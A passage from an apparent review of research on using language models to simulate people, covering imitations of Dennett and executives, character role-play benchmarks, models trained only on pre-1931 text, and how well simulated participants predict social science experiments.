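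Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work identified his answer 51 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing and the 80 per cent the researchers had expected. Someone who recognised Dennett's answer to about 39 per cent of the questions and guessed the rest would get the same score. On two questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's own. Readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts, and people recruited from the general public did little better than chance.

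The experts were judging which answer sounded most like Dennett, so they could have chosen one that had his style but stated a view he rejected. Their mistakes therefore don't show that the model reproduced his opinions. The model could also draw on decades of his published work on consciousness and robots. A question he had never considered would be a harder test of whether the model could reason as he did.

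### Chief executives without their answers

Researchers often want to simulate people they can't get answers from. For *Using Large Language Models to Construct Virtual Top Managers*, Garzon-Vico, Komalapati and colleagues (2026) collected interviews, news articles and annual reports for 25 heads of drug and biotechnology companies. Software scored these texts from 0 to 10 on five moral concerns: harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The researchers then used OpenAI's assistants to build four versions of each executive and gave every version a standard questionnaire about the same concerns.

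| Information given to the assistant | How well its answers matched the moral scores from the texts |
|---|---|
| Age, gender, education and career | Little consistent relationship |
| The executive's texts | Little consistent relationship |
| Moral scores, with age, gender, education and career | Correlations of 0.60 to 0.67 on four concerns, 0.18 on authority |
| Moral scores and the texts | Moderate, and less stable |

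Garzon-Vico and colleagues conclude that moral scores make simulated executives more faithful. But the assistants that received those scores had in effect been given the answers. An assistant whose prompt says that an executive cares strongly about loyalty is following an instruction when it says so on a questionnaire. The scores could also misrepresent the executive, because the software could have misread the texts or a speechwriter could have written them. A version built from the texts might then be closer to the real executive and still be rated less faithful.

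The researchers also used the moral scores to simulate 181 executives, asked them whether it was acceptable to kill one person to save several others, and compared their answers with those of 307 ordinary people. Among the ordinary people, those more concerned about harm tended to be less willing to sacrifice someone (a standardised coefficient of about −0.25). In the simulations, this relationship changed direction between repeated runs when one moral score was used at a time, and stayed close to zero when all five were used.

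Garzon-Vico and colleagues suggest that this weaker aversion to harm may be realistic, since executives tend to reason about outcomes. It could just as easily be a failure of the simulation, and the study can't show which because no executives answered the questions.

### Turning a biography into memories

Researchers who simulate dead people have to rely on what others recorded. Shao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Character-LLM*, fine-tuned a separate copy of the base model LLaMA 7B for each of nine figures, including Beethoven, Cleopatra, Julius Caesar and Lord Voldemort. They wanted each copy to learn from experiences, as a person does, so they turned biographies into scenes.

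They started with a profile, usually a Wikipedia article. The assistant GPT-3.5 read part of it and listed scenes that had probably happened, then wrote each scene as a script with dialogue and the main character's thoughts. For example, according to Wikipedia, Beethoven's father taught him harshly, so GPT-3.5 wrote scenes of the lessons. It wrote an average of about 1,600 scenes, or 750,000 words, for each figure.

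Shao and colleagues also wanted to stop characters from showing knowledge they shouldn't have, such as an ancient Roman writing Python code. They added a small number of "protective" scenes to the training data, in which someone presses the character about such things and the character is confused. After this training, the characters also professed ignorance when asked new questions of this kind. The knowledge may still be in the network. Researchers use truth probes to study the separate question of whether playing a character changes what a model represents as true.

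ChatGPT helped write more than 1,300 interview questions, and language models helped score the answers. The trained characters did better than Alpaca and Vicuna, two early assistants, although the model's general knowledge sometimes got mixed up with the characters' memories.

These results are better evidence about consistency than about historical accuracy. An article of a few thousand words doesn't contain enough information for 750,000 words of experience, so GPT-3.5 must have invented most of the details. If the simulated Beethoven describes a particular lesson with his father, he may be accurately recalling a scene that GPT-3.5 made up. Using a base model is also less of an advantage here than it might seem, because an assistant wrote everything the model learned about being Beethoven.

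### Decisions in and out of the novel

Invented details are less of a problem with fictional characters, since a novel is the final authority on what its characters did. *Character is Destiny* (2024) uses novels to test whether models can predict a character's decisions. GPT-4 finds an important decision in a novel and writes a question about it with four options, one of which is what the character does. The model being tested then answers the question in character, using only material from before the decision.

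AI Engineer's *The Miranda Hypothesis* (2026), an account of a talk by the data scientist Jacob Thomas, gives results for this test. The assistant GPT-4o chose correctly 76 per cent of the time, and CoSER-70B, a model fine-tuned to play characters from 771 books, did so 93 per cent of the time. Guessing would be correct 25 per cent of the time. But cutting off the text doesn't remove the rest of the novel from the model's training data. A model that has learned the plot of *Pride and Prejudice* can predict that Elizabeth Bennet will refuse Mr Collins without inferring anything about her character. Obscure novels, or ones published after the model's training ended, would make a fairer test.

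A novel also gives no definite answer to questions outside its plot. In *Literary characters and GPT-4*, Abrams (2025) had the assistant play the dictator game as 148 characters from the seventeenth to the twenty-first century. According to figures quoted in Sex, Drugs and Economics' *GPT-4 tells us how literary characters would play the dictator game* (2025), 50 per cent of decisions by seventeenth-century characters were selfish, compared with 19 per cent by twenty-first-century ones. The overall figure was 28 per cent, compared with 51 per cent among real people.

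The decline is a finding about how GPT-4 represents these characters, because the procedure used the books only through what GPT-4 had learned about them. GPT-4 identified the best-known characters of each century, made their decisions, named the personality traits behind the decisions, and rated whether those traits were good or bad. Abrams suggests that readers may have made classics of books with attractive characters, which could explain why the characters were kinder than real people. Another possible explanation is that GPT-4 is bad at playing selfish characters.

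### Villains who shout

Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, found this weakness in a range of assistants. They took 800 characters from scenes in fiction, 200 at each of four moral levels, and gave the models a description of the character and the scene. The prompt told the model that it was an expert actor. Another language model then listed the ways in which the performance didn't fit the character's traits and rated each one from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe). The score was

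$$S=5-0.5D-0.1D_m+0.15T$$

where D is the sum of these ratings, Dₘ is the worst single rating, and T is the number of times the character speaks. A character who speaks six times and makes two mistakes, rated 2 and 3, scores 5 − 2.5 − 0.3 + 0.9 = 3.1.

| Type of character | Average score |
|---|---|
| Moral paragon, such as Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables* | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| Egoist | 2.71 |
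| Villain, such as Joffrey in *A Game of Thrones* | 2.62 |

Most of the drop comes between good characters with flaws and egoists, so the models already struggle to portray ordinary selfishness. Being a good assistant didn't help much with playing villains. Claude Opus 4.1 with reasoning on tied for first in a ranking of general conversation but came fourteenth of eighteen on villains. GLM-4.6 was the best at playing villains, though it ranked tenth in conversation. In the models that could work with or without reasoning, turning it on made their portrayals of villains very slightly worse.

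One scene involves two schemers from a fantasy series. In the original, Queen Maeve uses her shape-shifting to try to seduce King Erawan so that she can get into his tower. Claude Opus 4.1 had them insult and threaten each other, and Maeve gave away valuable information for almost nothing. GLM-4.6 wrote a tense conversation in which they tested each other. Yi and colleagues say that models often replace manipulation with crude aggression, perhaps because safety training discourages deceit more than anger.

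Yi and colleagues' explanation is plausible, and it fits the assistants' poor results on SimBench's surveys of Machiavellianism. But they didn't test any base models, so they couldn't measure what safety training had changed. Something else also seems to be involved, because in their results the trait "loyal" led to larger average penalties than "manipulative" at every moral level where both appeared, and larger ones than "cruel" among egoists and villains. Schemers may also be hard to write because a scheme has to make sense. Comparing a base model with its post-trained version on the same scenes would help separate these explanations.

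An assistant playing a fraudster or a tyrant may be too honest or too obviously nasty. This is a problem for research because the error is systematic, so averaging over a thousand runs won't remove it.

### Agreement with a character's reputation

Some researchers compare a model's portrayal of a character with how people see that character. InCharacter, a widely used test, makes this comparison for personality. It uses interviews because, as *Crafting Customisable Characters with LLMs* (2024) explains, a character's answers to a self-report questionnaire may conflict with the personality it actually displays. For example, an assistant playing Voldemort might choose the kindest answers on a questionnaire but be cruel in conversation.

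In the version that AI Engineer describes, GPT-4 interviewed 32 characters, whom another assistant, GPT-3.5, played by default. The researchers compared the personality profile from each interview with how people perceive the character. On the 16Personalities scale, which sorts people by traits such as introversion or extraversion, the profiles matched people's perceptions on 80.7 per cent of dimensions, excluding those on which people's view of the character was ambiguous.

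An accuracy of 80.7 per cent is respectable but less impressive than it sounds. If each dimension has two possible results, guessing would get half of them right. If errors were independent, a character's full four-dimension profile would be correct only about 42 per cent of the time.

Language models can be very good at judging reputations. Cao and Kosinski (2024), in *Large language models and humans converge in judging public figures' personalities*, had ChatGPT-4 and 600 people rate 226 public figures. The model's ratings correlated with the people's average ratings at 0.76 to 0.87. *Large language models know how the personality of public figures is perceived* points out that a politician's perceived personality affects elections whether or not the perception is accurate. A campaign that wants to know how voters see a candidate should therefore use the candidate's reputation as its standard,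 but a historian who wants to know what the candidate thought should not.

### Hamilton and the musical

Thomas uses Hamilton to show how much a person's reputation can differ from the historical record. When Thomas prompted an assistant to speak as Hamilton and asked why he worked so hard, it talked about being an orphan and an immigrant, building a nation's credit, and refusing to die forgotten. Thomas thinks this sounds like the hero of the 2015 Broadway musical *Hamilton* rather than the drier, more legalistic man in the documents.

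When asked about slavery, the simulated Hamilton said he had opposed it throughout his public life and had belonged to the New York Manumission Society, which worked against it. The real Hamilton did belong to the society, but he also handled transactions involving enslaved people for his in-laws and clients, and he depended on slaveholders as political allies. The simulation omitted these transactions and alliances. A test based on perceived personality could still score it highly, because the answer is coherent and fits the popular image of Hamilton.

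The omission alone doesn't prove the simulation wrong. A real politician, asked for his position on slavery, might also have mentioned the society and left out the transactions. To decide what Hamilton would have said, a historian would need to study how he spoke about slavery to particular audiences, as well as what he did.

Thomas's "Miranda hypothesis", named after the musical's writer, Lin-Manuel Miranda, offers an explanation. The *Federalist Papers*, most of which Hamilton wrote, contain about 175,000 words. Lyrics, reviews, lesson plans and online discussions of the musical contain far more, and next-token training doesn't prioritise a letter from 1789 over a social media post from 2019. The model therefore produces a mixture that doesn't match Hamilton at any point in his life. Post-training could make this worse if the people who rate answers prefer the Hamilton they already recognise.

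Thomas hasn't yet tested the hypothesis, and the slavery answer has other possible causes. It may have come from modern biographies, including the one by Ron Chernow that inspired the musical. Post-training may also have made the assistant less likely to speak as someone with a compromised position on slavery. A model trained only on text from before the musical couldn't have learned from the musical, but it would still mix what different writers had said about Hamilton.

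Thomas's example of Abraham Lincoln is stronger, because Lincoln wrote down his answer to almost the same question. The assistant played Lincoln in 1847, when he was a congressman and opposed President Polk's war with Mexico. Thomas asked when a president may take the country to war without Congress. The simulated Lincoln defended the president's power to act in an emergency and added that history had vindicated those who acted to preserve the Union, although the Civil War was still more than a decade away. In February 1848, the real Lincoln argued in a letter that Congress had the power to make war so that no one man could bring it about.

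Thomas plans to test whether better source material prevents such errors. An assistant will answer five questions as Lincoln at each of four points in his life, with three different prompts. One gives only the date, another adds Lincoln's writings from the time, and another adds a modern biography. An expert who doesn't know which prompt produced an answer will score all 60. Anachronism counts for 40 per cent of the score, agreement with the documents for 35, and plausibility in context for 25, with no credit for sounding like Lincoln.

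Thomas predicts that the date alone will produce the most anachronism and Lincoln's writings the least, while the biography will make Lincoln convincing but misleadingly coherent. The design is good because the results could prove this prediction wrong. But each question gets only one answer under each prompt, so chance could have a large effect, and repeating the runs would take very little effort.

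Another way to avoid a misleading reputation is to invent the person. Human Simulacra, a benchmark for simulated people, uses invented characters to avoid the problems of using real people. An invented character has no popular portrayal, such as a musical, that could conflict with the facts, and there is no real person whose views the model might misrepresent. However, the model can be judged only against the story the researchers wrote, so a perfect score would show that it can keep to a story but not that it can predict a real person.

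### Permission to imitate

Real people can object to being imitated, and a convincing imitation may deceive others about the person's views. Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2026) tested how convincingly an assistant could imitate public figures in *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original*. They took 520 answers that 112 politicians, journalists and other public figures gave on *Question Time*, a BBC programme in which a panel answers audience questions. They then gave GPT-4 Turbo the same questions and the first paragraph of each speaker's Wikipedia article, and told it to mimic the speaker.

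A representative sample of 948 British adults rated the answers. On average, they found the imitations more authentic, relevant and coherent than the speakers' real answers. The advantage in authenticity was large when they saw one answer at a time and small when they saw both together. They gave lower ratings to real answers that the researchers had attributed to the wrong speaker, so they weren't simply accepting everything.

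Part of the imitations' advantage comes from comparing writing with speech. Herbold told 404 Media, in *Scientists Asked AI to Impersonate 112 Public Figures*, that the comparison of coherence was a bit unfair because the panellists were talking off the cuff in front of cameras. The imitations are still just as deceptive to someone who reads them as quotations.

Raters judged about half of the imitations dissimilar in content to the originals. Herbold and colleagues examined 50 of these dissimilar pairs and found 13 in which the imitation took a different position from the real speaker. From this, they estimate that about 13 per cent of all the imitations did so. They hadn't told the model what position to take, so a propagandist who did could produce many more. The result also suggests that the public's sense of authenticity is a poor check on a simulation, because people here judged the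 imitations more authentic than the originals.

The raters had agreed to take part in a study, but the researchers didn't tell them until the end that a model had written some of the answers. Over 85 per cent thought that any use of AI in debates should be made explicit. The study's ethics statement covers the raters' consent but doesn't mention the panellists'. The researchers rely on an exception in British copyright law to use the broadcasts. Permission to copy a politician's words for research doesn't settle whether researchers may invent new ones and show them to hundreds of voters as real, even for a few minutes.

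Garzon-Vico and colleagues kept their executives anonymous. This prevents a simulation's views on killing one person to save several from being attributed to the executives, but it also prevents people who know them from judging the simulation. Consent is an even harder problem when the person can no longer give it. Thomas's project began as an attempt to help someone with advanced dementia communicate, before anyone had gathered the documents it would have needed. The simulation resembled the person closely enough to be painful, but it didn't help them communicate.

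Schwitzgebel and colleagues asked Dennett's permission before having a model imitate him, according to Vice's *In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher*. They chose a living philosopher over someone like Kant partly so they could ask him what he thought of the model's answers. Getting permission was more considerate, and it also improved the experiment, because a person who agrees to be imitated can say where the imitation is wrong.

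## Participants from models trained only on old text

Wilkens (2026), in *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies*, points out that no living person can describe social life before about 1930 from experience. Nobody can say where a model's imitation of a Victorian mill worker goes wrong, as Dennett could for a model's imitation of him. Psychologists who wonder whether people trusted strangers more in 1850 can read what people wrote then, but they can't ask them new questions.

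Varnum, Baumard and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models based on historical text could offer informative tools*, proposed questioning historically bounded models in place of people who are no longer alive to answer. These models are trained only on text written before a stated date. Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s* quotes their suggestion that the responses of such "faux individuals" could in principle reflect the psychology of past societies.

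A 2024 study of GPT-3, described by Wilkens, gives the idea some support. GPT-3's training text ended in October 2019, but the model reproduced the differences between American partisans over COVID-19 policy in 84 per cent of cases. Text from before the pandemic evidently contained enough about the two parties to predict their attitudes to it. But the researchers could check those predictions only because real Democrats and Republicans later formed views about the pandemic.

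### Why a modern model can't simply pretend

Training a model from scratch is expensive, so it would be convenient if a modern one could play someone from the past. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) gave the assistant GPT-4o passages from books published between 1905 and 1914, told it the date, and asked it to continue in the same style. For comparison, they trained a small base model, GPT-1914, only on books from 1880 to 1914. They had a classifier estimate when each continuation was written, and compared its estimates with those for real passages using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if two distributions are identical.

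| Model | Divergence from real passages |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with one example of period prose | 0.310 |
| GPT-4o, with twenty examples | 0.350 |
| GPT-1914 | 0.006 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned on about 2,000 period passages | 0.002 |

GPT-4o's prose still looked like twenty-first-century writing even with extra examples. Fine-tuning appears to solve the problem, but the classifier only estimates dates, so it could give an early date to a modern idea in old-fashioned wording.

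Underwood and colleagues therefore turned to human judges. They chose 250 passages on subjects that people now see differently, such as beriberi, which many doctors then blamed on a fungus, and sunrise on the moon, which a writer in 1913 imagined as richly coloured. Experts rated 80 per cent of a fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini's answers plausible for 1914, compared with 64 per cent of GPT-4o's and 48 per cent of the ordinary GPT-4o-mini's. The experts found the task difficult and often had to look things up. Nobody in 1914 would have written disclaimers such as "in 1914, it is not yet known that", which appeared in up to a fifth of some models' answers, but the ratings did not take these into account.

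A second group of experts had the easier task of picking out the real passage when it was shown beside the three models' answers. They chose the real passage 56 per cent of the time, the fine-tuned model's answer 30 per cent, GPT-4o's 10 per cent and GPT-4o-mini's 4 per cent. Fine-tuning had made the imitation much better, but the experts could still often tell it from the original.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer assistants match period style far more closely. But their knowledge of later events is also an obstacle. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that telling a model to ignore everything after some date doesn't reliably remove that knowledge, especially when the later events are related to the question only through cause and effect. An assistant playing a German shopkeeper in 1913 might never mention the coming war and still be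 gloomier about the future than real shopkeepers were.

### Testing the boundary

The models that avoid this problem by being trained only on old text are recent and mostly small. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained Talkie on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and case law. They chose that date because American copyright has expired on earlier works. Talkie has 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913, the last full year before the First World War. Both models have base and post-trained versions. Ranke-4B is a family of models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946.

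To check that a model's knowledge stops where it should, Luo and colleagues measured how surprising it finds descriptions of 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025, taken from Wikipedia. If the model gives the tokens of a description the probabilities p₁ to p_T, and the description is B bytes long (roughly one byte per letter), the surprise in bits per byte is

$$\mathrm{BPB}=-\frac{1}{B\ln 2}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_t$$

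Dividing by bytes instead of tokens allows a comparison between models that split text into tokens differently.

| Model | Version | Parameters | Cutoff | Bits per byte, earlier events | Bits per byte, later events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | Base | 13 billion | 1930 | 1.138 | 1.605 |
| TypewriterLM | Base | 7.24 billion | 1913 | 1.235 | 1.604 |
| GPT-1900 | Base | 3.29 billion | 1900 | 1.455 | 2.038 |
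| Mr. Chatterbox | Not stated | 0.34 billion | 1899 | 1.671 | 2.254 |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | Not stated | 1.2 billion | 1875 | 1.650 | 1.960 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Post-trained | 8 billion | 2023 | 0.855 | 1.214 |

For descriptions 100 bytes long, Talkie's average surprisal is about 114 bits for earlier ones and about 161 bits for later ones, so it assigns a typical later description a probability about 100 trillion times lower.

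The later descriptions are probably not just harder to predict, because Llama's surprise stays about level through the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, while the historical models' surprise rises around their cutoffs. Llama's figure for later events is based on only 38 events. The test is less good at finding small leaks. If a model had learned of ten out of a thousand later events, its average surprise would hardly change.

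Luo and colleagues therefore also asked the models about 1,744 of the events. Under the strict criterion, a model recalled an event if its answer gave the right year and some correct information that wasn't in the question. Post-trained Talkie recalled 34.5 per cent of events from before its cutoff and none from after it. When the year didn't have to be right, the figures were 53.3 and 0.9 per cent. The better post-trained version of TypewriterLM recalled 6.2 per cent of earlier events and 0.1 per cent of later ones under the strict criterion. TimeCapsuleLLM recalled nothing from either period, so its failure to recall later events doesn't show that its training data excluded them.

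### How later knowledge gets in

Some leaks come from wrong dates. Nearly all of TypewriterLM's training text consists of books from Harvard's library, whose catalogue may date a periodical by the year it began. The model had learned that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, which Luo and colleagues traced to a later volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882. An earlier version had learned about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably from a journal of the House of Representatives that began in 1789. Leaks can also come from modern introductions and footnotes in old books. Levine and colleagues filtered Talkie's training text for anachronistic phrases, but the model still learned some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany.

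Older text recognition systems, which turn scanned pages into text, make so many errors that in experiments by Levine and colleagues, a model learned only 30 per cent as efficiently from their output as from human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70 per cent. Newer systems built on language models are more accurate, but they sometimes insert modern facts into the old text. The Talkie team is developing its own recognition system to avoid both problems.

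The hardest leak to prevent comes from teaching the model to converse, since there were no chatbot dialogues in 1930 to train on. Levine and colleagues first trained Talkie on questions and answers drawn from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then trained it to give replies that Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated highly, and finally trained it on conversations between Talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. After this process, a smaller version of Talkie spoke in listicles.

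Luo and colleagues were stricter, requiring every word in TypewriterLM's example answers, apart from common function words such as "the", to come from a single passage of old text. Even so, a modern model wrote the questions for the first thousand answers and helped decide which examples to keep. These methods are better at keeping out modern vocabulary than modern ideas about what makes a good answer.

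A sound training cutoff also doesn't place the model in a particular year. In Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, the historian Benjamin Breen asked Talkie what year it was in 100 separate runs, and the median answer was around 1860. When he asked about the president in another run, the answer was Buchanan, with Lincoln expected to succeed him. Breen suspects that the etiquette manuals shifted the conversational version towards the Victorian era, while the base model has good knowledge of the 1920s. A researcher who wants participants from 1930 therefore has to set the date in the prompt, as with any other trait, and check that the model responds to it.

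### The Chronologic benchmark

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, September 2026) tests how well models do this. It has 866 questions based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930, and it avoids famous authors whose work models might have memorised. Each question specifies a context. In one, the model must say how important the British official Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India, as Baman Das Basu, an Indian nationalist historian, would have answered in 1922. Basu wrote that Indians took the lead and had founded the Hindu College long before Macaulay wrote on the subject. A wrong answer, taken from a colonial government report of 1882, gives Macaulay the credit. Both are authentic period prose, so a model can't find the right one by style alone.

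The first scoring method checks whether a model gives the real answer a higher probability than the wrong ones. Talkie's base model did best. It gave the real text the highest probability on 39.5 per cent of questions with a missing phrase or sentence and 24.9 per cent of those that called for a new passage. Its "modern twin", a base model with the same design and amount of computation but trained on web text, scored 18.2 and 13.6 per cent. This is good evidence that the old text itself makes a difference, though Talkie was still wrong on most questions.

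In the second, models write their own answers, and Claude models compare them with the real ones. The table gives scores out of 100, and all the models in it are post-trained. The last column is the average difference between the requested date and the date a classifier assigned to the answers.

| Model | Missing text | New passages | Knowledge and inference | Years too modern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
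| Talkie | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 | 12.6 |
| GPT-4o | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 | 79.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.6 | 44.0 | 68.9 | 27.5 |
| GPT-5.6 | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 | 6.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 | 4.0 |

Assistants whose training included text from after 1930 now write far better period answers than the model trained only on earlier text. They also use the context they are given: GPT-5.4's score for new passages fell from 68.0 to 54.3 when Underwood and colleagues attached the wrong contexts to the questions. New passages remain the weak point, since real period answers average 90 on this scale. The models exaggerate what makes the past seem strange, putting too many thees and thous in novels and making women too pious. Reasoning models can often tell their own poor answers from real ones, choosing the real one 71 to 84 per cent of the time when offered both.

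One convincing answer may be enough for a history lesson, but a simulated sample also needs the right proportion of people to give each answer. Free writing doesn't test those proportions, and post-training tends to distort them. Underwood and colleagues suggest that researchers could use a model with accurate probabilities to measure, for example, how likely a piece of advice from a 1910 conduct book was in other years, countries and kinds of writing. They say that no model they tested is good enough for such a study.

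### Living people meet a model from 1930

Yakura and colleagues used Talkie as a stimulus rather than as a stand-in for human participants. Their experiment, with 240 adults in Britain and the United States, tested whether talking to the model would change people's belief that morals have declined. Mastroianni and Gilbert had found this belief to be widespread, although people's ratings of their own contemporaries have stayed fairly stable over the decades.

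Participants first rated how much people today, 20 years ago and 100 years ago valued being kind, honest, nice and good, on a scale from 1 to 7. They were then randomly assigned to talk to Talkie (121 people) or the modern assistant GPT-5.5 (119 people), and learned what kind of model it was. After a short conversation, they predicted how the model would complete four sentences, such as one on whether a married woman should take a paid job if her husband can support the household. They predicted both a verdict and a reason, and had three attempts at each sentence, with a score after each attempt. They then had another conversation with the model and repeated the ratings. The typical session lasted 22 minutes.

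| Measure | Talkie, before | Talkie, after | GPT-5.5, before | GPT-5.5, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of people 100 years ago | 5.49 | 4.66 | 5.54 | 5.39 |
| Rating of people 20 years ago | 5.62 | 5.24 | 5.65 | 5.45 |
| Today's rating minus the rating for 100 years ago | −0.80 | 0.07 | −0.61 | −0.54 |
| Share saying people value morality less today than 100 years ago | 61.2% | 40.5% | 53.8% | 50.4% |

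With Talkie, the perceived decline disappeared. The change was 0.79 points larger than with GPT-5.5 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.44 to 1.15). It came from lower opinions of the past, while ratings of people today hardly changed. Participants' views of how well people lived up to their values also changed by 0.61 points more than with GPT-5.5. Participants were more likely to say that the conversation had changed how they saw the past and present, but no more likely to say that it had made them reconsider their own values. Those who predicted the model's answers better didn't change their minds more.

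Random assignment shows that the choice of model caused the difference. Yakura and colleagues argue that an experiment of this kind must meet four requirements to support any further conclusions. Researchers must document the texts the model was trained on and not mistake its answers for the beliefs of a population. They must show that the date boundary holds in the whole system that participants use, including prompts and safety filters. They must report how they chose what participants saw, and they must say what the comparison model holds constant.

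The choice of sentences matters a great deal because participants learned about 1930 mainly through the subjects on which its writing is most shocking today. The twelve possible topics included contraception, interracial marriage, same-sex relations and spanking, and the two models took opposite sides on ten of them. Participants may have reasonably inferred that people who opposed interracial marriage cared less about kindness, but the model didn't show that. Their final ratings fit the evidence that morals haven't declined, but they could have reached those ratings for the wrong reason.

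The comparison is also loosely controlled. GPT-5.5 differs from Talkie in size, style and ability, and only one group knew that it was talking to a model from the past. Yakura and colleagues accept that they measured the combined effect of all the differences. They suggest using Talkie's modern twin as a closer control, but talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* lists it only as a base model, so it would first need the same conversational training. Yakura and colleagues also describe the Talkie in their experiment as instruction-tuned in one place and as having no instruction tuning in another. They measured the effect within minutes, so it may not last.

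### Whose minds are in the text

The experiment does include one small check on Talkie as a participant. Eight of the twelve sentences came from old Gallup polls, so Yakura and colleagues could compare the model's usual verdict with the majority's. The two verdicts matched on five of the eight. Guessing by coin flip would match at least that many more than a third of the time. The comparison is also imperfect because the polls were from after 1930, but no earlier ones exist on these topics.

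Disagreement between these models and polls is unsurprising, because the people who wrote for print were never a cross-section of the public. Breen asked Talkie for its age, profession and home in 70 runs. The speakers it described were overwhelmingly male, often lived in London, and tended to be physicians, journalists and gentlemen. Records of ordinary speech are scarce. The proceedings of the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, make up only 0.07 per cent of TypewriterLM's training text, and even their witness testimony passed through shorthand writers and editors.

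Varnum told Scientific American that researchers might correct for this bias by fine-tuning the models, weighting their answers, or checking them against other historical evidence. Argyle and colleagues used weighting for voters, and it has the same limit here. If most of a model's training text about farm labourers came from landowners and novelists, giving its simulated labourers more weight would only amplify those writers' ideas of them. Breen's proposal to build characters from court testimony, parish records and inventories of dead people's belongings is more promising, because it adds evidence about the people who are missing.

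Even a perfect model of the surviving text might not be a model of the minds behind it. Andreas argues that predicting text well requires inferring its author's beliefs, and this applies to dead authors as much as to living ones. But the model can infer only the author as they appear in print. An etiquette writer, for example, describes how people should behave at dinner, not what they did or privately thought. Breen says in Res Obscura that language models have no privileged access to anyone's inner life, and would use them to explore an era's "mental furniture", meaning the assumptions, authorities and vocabulary its writers shared. This is a more realistic aim than recovering private feelings, and historians can check the results against the books.

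Yakura and colleagues propose a stricter check for individuals. Researchers would continue training a historical model on one person's writings up to some date, hold back the later writings, and test whether the model predicts them. A diarist who changed their mind after that date would be an especially good subject, because a model that copied their earlier opinions would get the answer wrong.

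## What results from simulated participants can establish

A diarist's later entries make a fair test because they exist but the model hasn't learned from them. Researchers mostly want simulated participants for questions nobody has answered yet, so they have to rely on how well the method did elsewhere.

A study that uses simulated participants might make any of four claims, and each needs its own evidence. For example, in an experiment comparing two messages that encourage vaccination, a model could correctly predict which message persuades more people even if its simulated participants all gave the same answer for reasons no human has, and even if its prediction for the next pair of messages was wrong.

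| Claim about the simulated participants | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| They predict the average result | Effects close to the human ones in size as well as direction, in experiments whose results the model couldn't have learned |
| They reproduce the spread of answers | Matching distributions, within groups as well as overall, and matching relationships between answers |
| They respond for the reasons people do | Answers that change when people's reasons would change, and stay the same when only the wording changes |
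| They can stand in for people in a new study | A known and acceptable error, on studies of the same kind, in whatever the conclusion depends on |

A simulation can predict an election correctly without resembling the voters, just as a bookmaker can. It can also imitate every kind of voter perfectly and still get the result wrong because it contains too many students. Simulated participants can stand in for people in a poll if they give the right spread of answers, even if they don't answer for human reasons. In a study of why people obey orders, their reasons need to match people's too.

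### Predicting the average result

Some early evidence from moral judgements was encouraging. Dillion, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI language models replace human participants?*, had GPT-3.5, an assistant, rate 464 scenarios after seeing 16 examples. The scenarios ranged from yelling at a server to seriously harming someone, and the model's ratings had a correlation of 0.95 with the average human ratings. In Axios' *Social scientists look to AI models to study human behavior* (2023), Kurt Gray, one of the researchers, wondered whether, if GPT gives the same answers as people, it would still be necessary to ask people.

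A model's ratings can correlate highly with people's and still contain large errors. If people rate three acts −2, 0 and 2 and a model rates them −4, 0 and 4, the correlation is a perfect 1, though two of the model's three ratings are wrong. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes this problem in two OpenAI assistants. Their ratings of 60 situations correlated highly with those of 940 people but differed clearly in 52. The models rated bad acts as worse than people did, and good and neutral acts as better.

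Experiments are a harder test than ratings because the model has to predict what difference a treatment makes. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 105,165 participants and 476 effects. They had GPT-4, an assistant model, answer as respondents in each condition, and predicted each effect from the difference in average answers between conditions. The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, at least as well as human forecasters' predictions did.

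The 2026 *Nature* version, *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The correlation stayed high for studies that had not been published or posted when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model can't have succeeded only by remembering results. In a second collection, made up of 15 megastudies (very large experiments that test many treatments at once), the correlations were lower but similar to those of pooled expert forecasts.

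GPT-4 was much worse at predicting the size of effects. According to Steve Bickley, an economics researcher at Queensland University of Technology, its predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (2024) found a similar pattern in 154 experiments from psychology and management. GPT-4 reproduced 76 per cent of the main effects and 47 per cent of the interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another. But only 19 per cent of its confidence intervals contained the original effect. It also produced significant effects in 72 per cent of cases where the original study found none. Most published experiments found an effect, so a model that nearly always finds one will seem accurate when tested on them.

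### The argument against replacement

Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024) replied to Dillion and colleagues in *AI language models cannot replace human research participants*. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, summarise their argument about validation, which has four steps when set out in full:

1. Even a model that almost always answers like people may fail on a particular new question.
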